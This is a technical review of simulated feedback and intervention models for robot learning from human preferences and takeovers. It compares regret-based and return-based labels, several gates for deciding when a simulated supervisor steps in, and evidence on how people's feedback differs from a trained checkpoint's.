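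Whether the prize is 11 or 9, an error-free labeller that uses return prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. The learner can't infer from these answers whether the risk is worth taking. A labeller that uses regret judges the decision, so it prefers both risky clips when the prize is 11 and the safe clip when it is 9.

Some noise would help the return-based labeller here. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often the labeller picks the option with less reward depends on the size of the difference in reward, so enough noisy answers can reveal whether the prize is 9 or 11. An oracle that never makes a mistake gives only the order of the rewards. Studies that use a perfect oracle as the easiest possible test may therefore get less information than they would from a less consistent labeller.

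Even with noise added, return-based preferences can fail to distinguish two tasks that call for different behaviour. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If the researcher adds two points to every step, the agent earns one point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. For two clips of equal length, the change raises both returns by the same amount, so return-based preferences are identical in the two tasks. Regret-based preferences differ because they compare each clip with the best behaviour, which has changed.

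*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner treats regret-based labels as if they came from returns, so that its estimated reward is really an estimate of the advantage. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), drawing on that research, points out that maximising this estimate still leads to an equivalent optimal policy. This result is theoretical, and an actual learner has limited data and imperfect estimates.

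### The policy behind the value estimates

A perfect policy's values are rarely available for complex tasks, so researchers who want to calculate regret have to rely on a well-trained agent's estimates. Metz and colleagues explored this in an appendix to their paper, using what they call the optimality gap:

$$\Delta = V_e(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V_e(s_H)\right)$$

Here V<sub>e</sub> is an expert's value estimate and H is the length of the segment. Individual experts' estimates were slightly too high or too low, so Metz and colleagues averaged four of them. Unlike true regret, the gap can be negative, when the segment went better than the expert's value network predicted.

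In the walking and running tasks, the gap gave almost the same information as the return, because the value estimates at the start and end of a segment were usually close and nearly cancelled out, unless the body had fallen over. Metz and colleagues saw more promise in tasks with sparse rewards, such as Atari games, where many segments earn nothing and so have the same return. The gap can still show which of those segments left the agent in a better position.

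They argue that errors in the value estimates are compatible with the noise other researchers have found in human labels. However, a similar amount of noise would not mean that the value network and people mislabel the same segments. The main experiments used returns, so they also leave open whether regret-style labels would change which type of feedback works best.

With a half-trained checkpoint, the gap is smaller for mistakes that the checkpoint would make itself. Suppose its value network predicts seven points from the start of clip A and four from the end. The arm earned three, so the gap is 7 − (3 + 4) = 0. The clip looks fine even though the arm knocked two parts onto the floor, because the checkpoint would have lost about as much. If the checkpoint is poor at untangling parts, its network might predict only two points from the start of clip B and four from the end. The arm earned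 one, so the gap is 2 − (1 + 4) = −3, and perfect play looks three points better than normal. Clip B still wins the comparison, but clip A's rating is too high.

Metz and colleagues also considered lowering a segment's rating whenever the agent did something the expert would not have done. They decided against it because it would penalise other valid solutions, including ones better than the expert's. A TAMER labeller that approves only the actions it would have chosen has the same weakness.

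*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also matters which policy produced the behaviour. The optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), scores an action as if a perfect policy took over afterwards. The paper instead uses Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) − V*(s), where π is the policy that took the action. Suppose an arm makes the right first move to untangle the parts, after which a perfect policy would box six. The move's optimal advantage is 0. If this arm would go on to box only four, the paper's score is 4 − 6 = −2.

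This score depends on how the agent would have continued, which a person watching a short clip may not know. Cho and colleagues' learning method, PPL, therefore needs a record of the policy behind each clip. When the record is missing, PPL can assume that the policy always takes the actions seen in the clip. This assumption reduced performance only slightly when all the data came from similar policies, but substantially when the policies differed more.

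### How the signal can change which algorithm looks best

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six robot-arm tasks. They trained an agent until it succeeded every time and used its value estimates to label 64-step segments by regret. The segments came from half-trained checkpoints with success rates of about 50%, or from a mixture of 20% and 50% checkpoints.

One rival was CPL, an earlier method that uses the optimal advantage and ignores which policy produced each segment. On a dataset that CPL's developers had released, PPL succeeded 65% of the time and CPL 64%, averaged over the six tasks. On Cho and colleagues' own data from 50% checkpoints, with all pairs of segments compared, PPL averaged 68% and CPL 51%.

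The new dataset differed from the old one in at least two ways. Cho and colleagues kept the steps that followed a success, which the earlier team had cut, and they did not retrain the labeller's value network on the recorded behaviour. They note that skipping the retraining may have made their labels noisier. Because they made both changes at once, the results do not show which one caused the gap, but how researchers prepare the data and labels can evidently determine whether one algorithm beats another.

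The labels may also have favoured PPL over another rival, P-IQL, because they were based on regret, which PPL uses to model preferences. P-IQL instead starts by fitting a reward function to the preferences. PPL did best in 14 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset and P-IQL in nine, but labels based on return might have produced a different split. In the door-opening task, PPL earned the highest return but had a fairly low success rate, which Cho and colleagues blame on an imprecise reward function.

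A smaller experiment varied the signal directly. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, compared TAMER, a standard method called Q-learning and their own algorithm, E-COACH. The agents had to find their way around a 10 by 10 grid. Each algorithm had 10 runs of 150 episodes with each of three signals:

- **Reward feedback** gives the immediate reward for the action.
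- **Policy feedback** gives 1 if the action matches the trainer's intended policy and 0 if it does not.
- **Advantage feedback** gives the action's advantage under the learner's own current policy, an idea based on evidence that people's feedback depends on how well the learner is doing.

| Algorithm | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Learned well | Learned well | Learned well |
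| Q-learning | Learned well | Learned well | Learned well |
| TAMER | Learned poorly | Learned well | Had difficulty |

A researcher who used only policy feedback could conclude that TAMER was as good as the others, while one who used only reward feedback would probably reject it. This is because TAMER chooses the action it predicts will get the best immediate feedback. Suppose turning left earns 1 point now and nothing later, while turning right earns nothing now and 10 points on the next step. Under reward feedback, TAMER learns to turn left. Policy feedback already takes the later points into account, so TAMER learns to turn right. Q-learning adds up future rewards itself, so it can learn to turn right from either signal.

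Advantage feedback is harder to analyse because it changes as the learner improves. Turning right gets strong praise while the learner usually turns left, but its advantage falls to zero once the learner always turns right. Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH, a variant of an algorithm designed for this kind of feedback, converges under all three signals. They offer no such proof for Q-learning with advantage feedback, although it worked in the experiment.

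The grid is a very simple task, and Shah and colleagues intended the runs mainly to illustrate their proofs. They also mention other experiments in which TAMER did well with advantage feedback, so its result with that feedback on the grid may depend on the setup. The problem with reward feedback is more general, because it follows from TAMER's failure to plan ahead. The feedback in these runs came from fixed formulas, not a checkpoint, so its relevance to checkpoint labellers is an inference.

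Karalus and Lindner avoided a detailed comparison between TAMER and the original COACH algorithm because the two make different assumptions about what human feedback means, which makes a fair test difficult. A researcher who wants to compare such algorithms can produce all three signals in the same simulation: the reward from the task, the approved action from a trained agent's policy, and the advantage from a value network trained on the learner's own behaviour. If the algorithms' ranking depends on the signal, the researcher needs to find out which signal people's feedback most resembles before recommending any of them.

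## When the simulated labeller steps in

A simulated labeller that takes control from the learner needs a corrective policy and a gate, which is a rule for when to interrupt. A checkpoint can supply the corrections but not the gate, so the researcher has to add one.

The timing of corrections matters even when they are equally good. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) describes a controlled test on a simulated drawer-opening task, in which an expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the attempt. With the same amount of expert data, the trained policy's success depended on when the expert took over.

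*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, distinguishes human-gated methods, in which a watching person decides when to take over, from robot-gated methods, in which a learned model decides. A simulated supervisor replaces the watching person, so it should step in when a person would, even if the person would step in late or unnecessarily.

### Random and value-gap gates

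The simplest gate ignores what the learner is doing. At every step t it starts a takeover with the same probability:

$$P(\text{intervene at } t) = p$$

A researcher can set p to match how often people intervene. This makes the random gate a useful baseline, because a gate that captures anything about human timing should predict takeovers better.

The chance of starting a takeover differs from the share of time the supervisor is in control, since takeovers can last many steps. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) drew both the wait before each takeover and its length at random. In the setting they label 30%, a takeover begins 1 to 10 steps after the last one ends and lasts 1 to 5 steps. The averages are 5.5 and 3, so the supervisor controls about 3/8.5, or 35%, of the steps.

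Their other gate responds to the learner's actions. It asks whether the corrective policy π<sub>c</sub> would do noticeably better than the learner's policy π in the current state, according to a reference value function:

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi_c(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi(s)) + m \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here m is the margin by which the learner's action must fall short, and p is close to 1. If p is 0.95, the gate usually fires when there is a gap, but it also has a 5% chance of firing at any step without one. Over 100 such steps, that would produce about five unnecessary takeovers if each lasted a single step. Luo and colleagues found that a relative margin worked well, where the gate detects a gap when the learner's action is worth less than 97% as much as the corrective policy's action.

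The policy behind Q<sup>ref</sup> may be much better than π<sub>c</sub>. Luo and colleagues had in mind a person who can see that a robot is doing badly but cannot do the task well. They varied the two separately on a simulated walking robot and found that the quality of Q<sup>ref</sup> mattered a great deal. With a weak corrective policy, which scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, the learner reached 103 using their best value function, 67 using one built from a mediocre policy's data and 34 using one built from a poor policy's data.

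Part of this sensitivity comes from their learning algorithm, RLIF, which gives the step before each takeover a reward of −1 and all other steps 0. The gate therefore effectively determines the reward function. With the same weak corrective policy and a random gate, the learner averaged only 19. A value-gap gate passes on information from a value function trained for the task, and RLIF is designed to use that kind of information. A comparison using this gate could therefore favour RLIF over algorithms that ignore the timing of takeovers.

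The value-gap gate also misses mistakes that the corrective policy shares with the learner. Suppose the best available action is worth 0.61, but the learner and the checkpoint would both nudge the object out of reach, an action worth 0.45. Both actions have the same low value under the reference value function, so there is no gap and the gate has only its 5% background chance of triggering. A person who knew the right move would probably step in.

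Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human operator on a real robot arm. RLIF learned to insert a peg in 20 minutes, succeeding in all 20 trials, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. The algorithm can evidently learn from one person's takeovers, but the experiment didn't measure whether that person intervened when the simulated gate would have.

### A gate that counts the effort of intervening

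A person may let a small mistake pass because stepping in is a nuisance. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) builds this reluctance into a gate based on the probit model, a standard model of yes-or-no choices. In the paper's example, a household robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a collision would do more harm. They also have to act on a prediction of the robot's next move, since they don't know it in advance.

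The probability of a takeover in state s is

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a|s)\, \Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}}[Q(s,a')] - c\Big)$$

The human policy π<sub>h</sub> gives the probability that the person would choose each action a. The policy π̂ is the person's mental model of the robot, so the second term in the bracket is the value the person expects from the robot's next action. The term c represents the effort of intervening. Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, turns the result into a probability.

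Suppose the person's action is worth 2 points more than what they expect from the robot. The chance of a takeover is then Φ(1), or about 84%, if c is 1, and Φ(−1), or about 16%, if c is 3. Unlike the value-gap gate, this gate makes a takeover gradually more likely as the mistake gets larger.

In their simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık used a trained expert as the human policy. For the mental model, they trained a network to imitate 100 attempts by the robot's initial policy. They adjusted the effort cost c for each task so that the expert intervened less than 30% of the time, rather than measuring it. They also widened the normal distribution, because action values in their tasks were on very different scales. For a drawer-opening task, they list a c of 60 and a standard deviation of 75. With those settings, the gate would fire about 21% of the time even if the person expected the robot to do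 equally well, since Φ(−60/75) is 0.21.

They then studied ten people supervising a real robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a hole. Each person first watched the robot make three attempts, to see what it could do. The participants received no instructions about how often to intervene and did so about 30–40% of the time, above the ceiling in the simulations. The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds and better than a rule that always predicted no takeover.

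Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their gate depends only on the current state, while a person may wait to intervene until the robot has failed in a recoverable way. Their simulated robot-arm tasks reduce this limitation slightly, because each state includes the three previous time steps.

### Eight people supervising a simulated robot

Teegavarapu and colleagues ran a pilot study to find out what people respond to when they take over. Eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 transitions (individual time steps), roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

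The arm learned while the participants watched. Its algorithm, HIL, stores human corrections alongside the robot's own experience. Teegavarapu and colleagues kept the gripper's starting position and the goal the same throughout each task to limit variation and speed up learning. With the simulator, they could also train a reference policy and value function for each task, which they used to score the recordings.

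They first calculated the ratio of the value of the learner's action to the value of the reference policy's action at the same moment, Q*(s, a<sub>learner</sub>) / Q*(s, a*). If people take over in response to bad actions, the ratio should be lower at takeovers than at other moments. It was nearly identical in both cases.

They then measured D<sub>t</sub>, the progress over the last k steps:

$$D_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

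This separated takeovers from other moments better. Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and task. In example recordings, people took over after the value had levelled off or fallen. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that human timing is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on recent history as well as the current state and action.

The study protocol may have encouraged this pattern. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If their instructions said this, the result partly shows that they followed instructions. A study that didn't tell participants when to intervene, just as Korkmaz and Bıyık's didn't tell them how often to, would be a stronger test of what people do unprompted.

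History can also matter in more than one way. A person may be tracking progress, or may notice a single mistake and need a moment to react, by which time the value has already fallen. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) instead assumes that the person mentally assigns a cost to the robot's actions and steps in when the accumulated error exceeds what they will tolerate. All three explanations predict poor progress before a takeover, so the pilot's progress measurements alone can't distinguish between them.

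### A gate based on recent progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a gate called the progress-aware model, or PAM:

$$P(\text{intervene at } t) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } D_t < \delta \\ \beta & \text{if } D_t \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

D<sub>t</sub> is again the progress over the last k steps, and δ is the least progress that counts as satisfactory. The supervisor intervenes with probability α if D<sub>t</sub> is below δ and with probability β otherwise.

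A slow drift shows how PAM differs from a value-gap gate. Suppose the robot arm in Lift is 30 steps from success if it acts optimally. With a reward of 1 on success and γ = 0.99, V* is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 0.740. The arm then drifts away from the object, and every step leaves it one step further from success. Each action wastes two steps, one to make the wrong move and one to undo it. The corrective policy would always choose the best action.

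| Step | Steps from success | V* | 97% of the best action's value | Value of the learner's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.740 | 0.718 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 33 | 0.718 | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.696 | 0.676 | 0.683 |
| 9 | 39 | 0.676 | 0.655 | 0.662 |

The learner's action is always worth more than 97% of the best one, so the value-gap gate never triggers. But V* falls by 0.064 over the nine steps, so a progress gate with k = 9 and δ = 0 intervenes with probability α. The probit gate has the same problem as the value-gap gate, because the difference between the two actions stays at about 0.015 however long the drift continues.

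The contrast depends on how often the robot chooses an action. If each decision covered a whole second of movement, a single bad action could waste far more than two steps, and the value-gap gate would detect it. When the robot makes many small movements per second, even a serious failure can consist of actions that each look nearly harmless.

### How well the gates predict takeovers

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested three gates on human data that they describe as held out. The action-suboptimality gate is their version of the value-gap approach, and the random gate intervenes as often as people did. Precision is the share of the steps flagged by a gate on which a person was really intervening. Recall is the share of human intervention steps that the gate flagged. F1 combines the two:

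$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The paper gives precision and recall, from which the other columns follow. A gate that fires at every step is added for comparison.

| Gate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Steps flagged per 1,000 | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM | 0.175 | 0.606 | 0.27 | 290 | 51 |
| Action suboptimality | 0.114 | 0.449 | 0.18 | 331 | 38 |
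| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.08 | 84 | 7 |
| Always fires | 0.084 | 1.000 | 0.15 | 1,000 | 84 |

PAM does best, and the action-suboptimality gate is only slightly better than always firing. But PAM still flags far too many steps. In every 1,000 steps it flags 290, and nobody was intervening on 239 of those. It also misses 33 of the 84 steps on which somebody was. Its accuracy is about 73%, while a gate that never fired would score 92%. Teegavarapu and colleagues chose F1 over accuracy because a supervisor who never steps in is useless for simulating interventions.

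These scores may make PAM look worse than it is. If the gate fires two steps before a person does, it gets no credit for those two steps, although the learner would receive almost the same help. A score that allowed a margin of about half a second would be fairer to all the gates. The scores also don't measure whether a gate with this many errors still ranks learning algorithms as people do.

The scores may also be slightly too high. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried every window from 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the combination with the best F1. They report using held-out data for both this tuning and the test, but don't say whether it was the same data. If it was, the advantage is probably small, because they tuned only two numbers on so many steps. They used one setting for all participants and tasks, which also limits overfitting but ignores any difference between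 patient and impatient supervisors.

### What the fitted parameters imply

The paper lists its settings as k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and, apparently, β = 0.377. The values of δ and β don't fit well with the idea of a person who steps in when progress stalls.

The fitted gate responds only when progress falls below −0.158. A stalled robot, such as one hovering beside the object, makes zero progress, which therefore counts as satisfactory. The gate would not respond to the drift in the example either, where V* fell by 0.064. To cross the threshold from the same starting point, V* would have to drop from 0.740 to below 0.582, which means going from 30 steps away to at least 54 within nine steps. Dropping the object might cause a decrease that large.

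This calculation assumes perfect value estimates, and the real ones were probably noisier. PAM flagged 29% of the steps in the prediction test, but the robot probably didn't suffer a setback of that size so often. The learned values may have fluctuated, or the test may have used a different scale from the one in the table of settings.

The value of β, 0.377, is even harder to explain. β is the chance of intervening when recent progress is acceptable, but in the prediction test people were intervening on only 8.4% of all steps. They were intervening on 17.5% of the steps that PAM flagged and about 4.6% of the others, which implies much lower probabilities. The test also can't have used a β of 0.377, because PAM would then have flagged at least 37.7% of all steps. The test presumably counted every step below the threshold as a predicted takeover, and no others.

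In the simulated training runs, a takeover continues for some time after the gate fires. Teegavarapu and colleagues drew its length from the shortest 75% of human takeovers, so the simulation omits the longest ones. If the gate fired with probability 0.377 at each free step, the learner would act alone for fewer than two steps on average between takeovers. Even if takeovers lasted only three steps, the supervisor would be in control about 65% of the time while the learner was doing well.

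Either the simulated supervisor intervened much more than people did, or β isn't the per-step chance the formula suggests. The paper doesn't report enough to tell which. A researcher who wants to reuse PAM should first run it and compare the share of steps under its control with the share in the human data. If the two differ greatly, re-estimating α and β would be better than copying them.

### Triggers that relieve human supervisors

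A gate that follows the trend in value can also do a practical job. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built one to take over work from the people who supervise real robots. When it detects that the robot is stuck, a recovery policy moves the robot towards a promising state from earlier attempts, and a person steps in only if that isn't enough. The trigger is based on a risk score:

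$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^i \big[\epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\big]$$

Each term in the sum measures how far one step's progress fell short of an expected rate, ε = 0.005. The window K covers eight steps, and γ<sub>r</sub> = 0.9 gives recent steps more weight. The factor 1 − V<sub>t</sub> lowers the score when the task is nearly complete. If the value stays flat, every term is positive and the risk rises, so this trigger responds to a plain stall that PAM, with its fitted threshold, would ignore.

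Adding this system to HIL-SERL, a method for learning from takeovers, cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% on five real manipulation tasks. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but each task had only 20 test attempts, so one or two successes change a task's score by 5 to 10 points.

Deng and colleagues report an F1 of 0.88 for their trigger, compared with PAM's 0.27, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.88 measures how well the trigger recognises declines, plateaus and sudden drops in value curves, using correct answers generated by a program rather than taken from human takeovers. PAM's score measures how well it predicts what people did, which is harder.

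An excellent automatic supervisor may simulate a human one poorly, because the two serve different purposes. A system that relieves a human supervisor should act as soon as its help would be useful, and earlier than a person if possible. A simulated supervisor in research should reproduce human delays and misjudgements, since the learning algorithm will have to cope with them later.

The two aims come closer in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025). Its method, AIM, learns from takeovers to predict when a person would intervene, so the robot can ask for help at those moments and nobody has to watch it constantly. In principle, researchers could use such a rule to decide when a simulated supervisor steps in. That would be a new use, and a rule trained on one group's takeovers would still need testing on other people.

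AIM is also meant to adapt as the learner improves, whereas PAM keeps the same window and threshold throughout training. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene++* that fixed rules suit a robot less well as it improves, because help that prevents repeated failures early on can later deprive it of practice. Their system learns during training when to help, and regularly withholds help for a while to see what the robot can do alone. Human supervisors may also change their standards as a robot improves, but this is only an inference, since the paper's argument concerns automatic assistance. If they do, a gate fitted to a whole training run would be too strict at some stages and too lenient at others.

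The two UniIntervene papers also show how unstable a human intervention rate can be. Both report how often people intervened when the robot learned with HIL-SERL alone:

| Task | Rate in *UniIntervene* | Rate in *UniIntervene++* |
|---|---|---|
| Tube insertion | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 30.5% | 63.1% |
| Folding a towel | 49.8% | 76.6% |

The studies came from the same university, used the same type of robot arm and had people intervene with the same kind of controller. The papers don't explain the difference, which could come from the operators, the task details or the length of training. The pilot by Teegavarapu and colleagues has a similar discrepancy within a single dataset. About 20% of its transitions were under human control, but the prediction test implies 8.4%. A gate tuned to one of these rates may be badly wrong for another group of people doing nominally the same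 task, so a simulated supervisor should be run at several rates before relying on a result.

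## How people's feedback differs from a checkpoint's

A frozen checkpoint responds to the same behaviour in the same way from the first episode to the last. People's responses also depend on what the learner did earlier, and their corrections have faults that a success rate doesn't capture.

### The same action, different feedback

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog made a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers showed participants all three routes and told them which kind of dog they had.

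Each participant watched three episodes and responded to every step using a slider from −50 to 50, which had labels such as a mild electric shock and treats. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, so all participants judged the same first step after seeing different histories.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response | Step's advantage for that dog |
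|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

Participants tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. Responses to the bad dog differed significantly from responses to the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls feedback policy-independent if it depends only on the quality of the action, and policy-dependent if it also depends on the learner's current policy. A checkpoint that approves only the actions it would have chosen gives policy-independent feedback, because its approval of an action doesn't change with the learner's policy.

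The obvious fix is to use the advantage under the learner's current policy. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 2, 5 and 8. The middle action's advantage is about 5 − 2 = 3 while the learner nearly always picks the worst action, and falls to about 5 − 8 = −3 once the learner nearly always picks the best.

This explains the reward for the bad dog but not the whole result. An alright dog that repeats its usual step has an advantage of zero, yet participants clearly punished it. They may have judged the step partly against the dog's past and partly against the shortest route. A simulated labeller could combine the two:

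$$f = w\,A^{\pi}(s,a) + (1-w)\,A^*(s,a)$$

Here f is the feedback, π is the learner's current policy, A* is the advantage under the best policy, and w is a weight fitted to human responses. The formula is a guess based on one step of a very simple task. It also predicts a harsher response to the good dog than to the alright one, which was not found in the experiment.

The researcher can calculate the first term by continually retraining a value network as the learner changes or, in a simulator, by restoring the state, forcing the action and letting the learner finish the episode several times. Either method would give the labeller more accurate information about the learner's policy than a person could have. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a human trainer has to estimate the policy by watching, so a realistic labeller should estimate it from recent episodes, and its estimate should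 lag behind a sudden improvement.

### What this means for COACH and TAMER

Policy-dependent feedback matters most in comparisons between algorithms that interpret feedback differently. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the assumption that feedback resembles the advantage. After feedback f on action a in state s, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

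$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a|s) is the direction of change that increases the probability of action a, and α sets the size of the step. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. If f equals the true advantage, the average update points in the direction that raises the policy's expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum.

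Because TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, it can pick the wrong one when praise becomes weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a small wheeled robot. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after one more reward for staying, it drove forward.

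If TAMER had predicted feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for driving, a single reward of 1 would have pulled the first prediction down, possibly below the second. COACH would have treated the same reward as a reason to stay more often. A checkpoint labeller that always gives +1 for a good action never produces this situation, so a simulated comparison could make TAMER look safer than it would be with people. The robot had only one trainer, a co-author of the paper, so the demonstration shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

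### Expectations of a competent robot

People also supervise a robot differently depending on how well it performs. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people watched a robot arm place coloured shapes in matching holes and could push it towards the right hole when they saw fit. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of its 64 attempts for half the participants and in 75% for the others. The researchers told everyone that the robot was learning, but it was following a fixed plan.

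| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People also corrected the good robot about a second earlier than the poor one in two of the three movement styles that Wang and colleagues tested. The researchers had predicted the opposite on all these measures. They suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and intervene at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

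The error rates are inconsistent with another result in the paper. If people missed 11.3% of the poor robot's 48 failures and left almost all of its 16 successes alone, about 26% of the uncorrected attempts would have been failures, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the good robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%. It is therefore safer to conclude that supervision depends on the robot's competence than to copy these rates into a simulation.

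This dependence could mislead researchers about algorithms that treat silence as approval, because silence may become more or less reliable as the learner improves. A gate could imitate the effect by adjusting its threshold to the learner's recent success rate. But each participant saw only one level of competence, so the study doesn't show whether a person's standards change as a robot learns.

### How good people's corrections are

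Teegavarapu and colleagues used their recordings of eight people supervising a simulated arm to measure the quality of the corrections. If the only reward comes on success, an action that leads to success in n steps has a value of about γ<sup>n</sup>, so values can be converted into steps. Their suboptimality ratio is

$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = 1 + \frac{\log_\gamma\big(Q^*(s,a)/Q^*(s,a^*)\big)}{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a^*)} = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

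where a* is the reference policy's action and n(s, a) is the number of steps to the goal after action a. Suppose γ is 0.99, the best action leads to the goal in 50 steps, and the person's action leads there in 150. The values are 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 0.605, and 0.99<sup>150</sup>, or 0.221. The logarithm on top is 100, the extra steps, and the one below is 50, so the ratio is 1 + 100/50 = 3.

The mean ratio was 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for human demonstrations. The reference policy scores 1.00 by construction.

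They also measured progress over each intervention segment of k steps:

$$\text{Progress} = \frac{1}{k}\log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{V^*(s_t)}{V^*(s_{t+k})}\right)$$

If a person takes control when the arm is 50 steps from the goal and hands it back 10 steps later at a distance of 44, the segment scores 6/10, or 0.6. An expert would score 1. In the recordings, 83.0% of segments scored below 1, including 30.1% that scored below 0, meaning that the arm ended up further from the goal. Even so, the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8–69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

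The mean ratio is harder to interpret than the progress scores. An ordinary wrong move, which wastes two steps, has a ratio of 1.04 (52/50) when the goal is 50 steps away but 3 when it is one step away. A mean above 3 could therefore come from small errors near the goal, from serious errors such as dropping the object, or from a value network that underestimates what people did. A median would be less sensitive to extreme cases.

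Teegavarapu and colleagues matched their half-trained checkpoints to people only on success rate and reported no suboptimality ratio for the checkpoints. A quick checkpoint and a slow person could therefore succeed equally often but show the learner very different movements.

This matters for any comparison that includes an algorithm that imitates corrections, because such an algorithm will copy a slow route as well as a quick one. Evidence that the source of the movements can change which method works best comes from Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. In adversarial imitation, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrator, and the learner earns a reward for behaviour with a high D. The researchers trained over 500,000 agents to compare ways of setting this up,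 including the formula for the reward:

| Reward formula | Value at D = 0.1 | Value at D = 0.5 | Did best with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | Demonstrations by trained agents |
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | Demonstrations by people |

These results apply when the learning algorithm handles the end of an episode so that the agent gets no bonus for merely surviving longer. Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, although their human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. The study used whole demonstrations and no half-trained checkpoints, so extending its conclusion to checkpoint corrections is an inference.

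Researchers can check a checkpoint's corrections by loading the states in which people took over, letting the checkpoint act from there, and calculating the same ratio and progress scores. If the checkpoint is too efficient, they can limit its speed and movements to what the controller people used allowed. Metz and colleagues note that feedback depends on the interface as well as the person, and some of the slowness in these recordings may come from a controller that could not turn the gripper.

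### A mistake or a different solution

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that people often follow a different solution from the learner's, such as grasping from the other side. They based this on finding that the fully trained learner's actions had values equal to or higher than those of people's actions in the same states, although people and the learner succeeded about equally often.

One agent's value function may undervalue a solution that the agent doesn't use. An optimal value function would give two equally quick solutions the same value, but the reference value function is only an estimate, and it is likely to be least accurate for states that the reference policy seldom visits. It may effectively predict what would happen if the reference policy took over.

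Suppose the reference policy grasps from the right and needs 30 steps. A person starts towards the left, on a route that takes 33 steps. After 10 steps, the person needs 23 more. If the reference policy took control then, it would need 40 more, 10 to undo the person's steps and 30 for its own route.

| How progress is measured | Steps left at the start | Steps left after 10 steps | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
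| By the person's own route | 33 | 23 | 1.0 |
| By the shortest route available | 30 | 23 | 0.7 |
| By the reference policy's route | 30 | 40 | −1.0 |

The person has done nearly as well as possible, but the reference value function would score the segment as going backwards. The claims that people's corrections are poor and that they follow different solutions both depend on the same value estimates, so some apparent errors may just be different solutions. The learner's solution could also score well because the learner and the reference policy were trained similarly.

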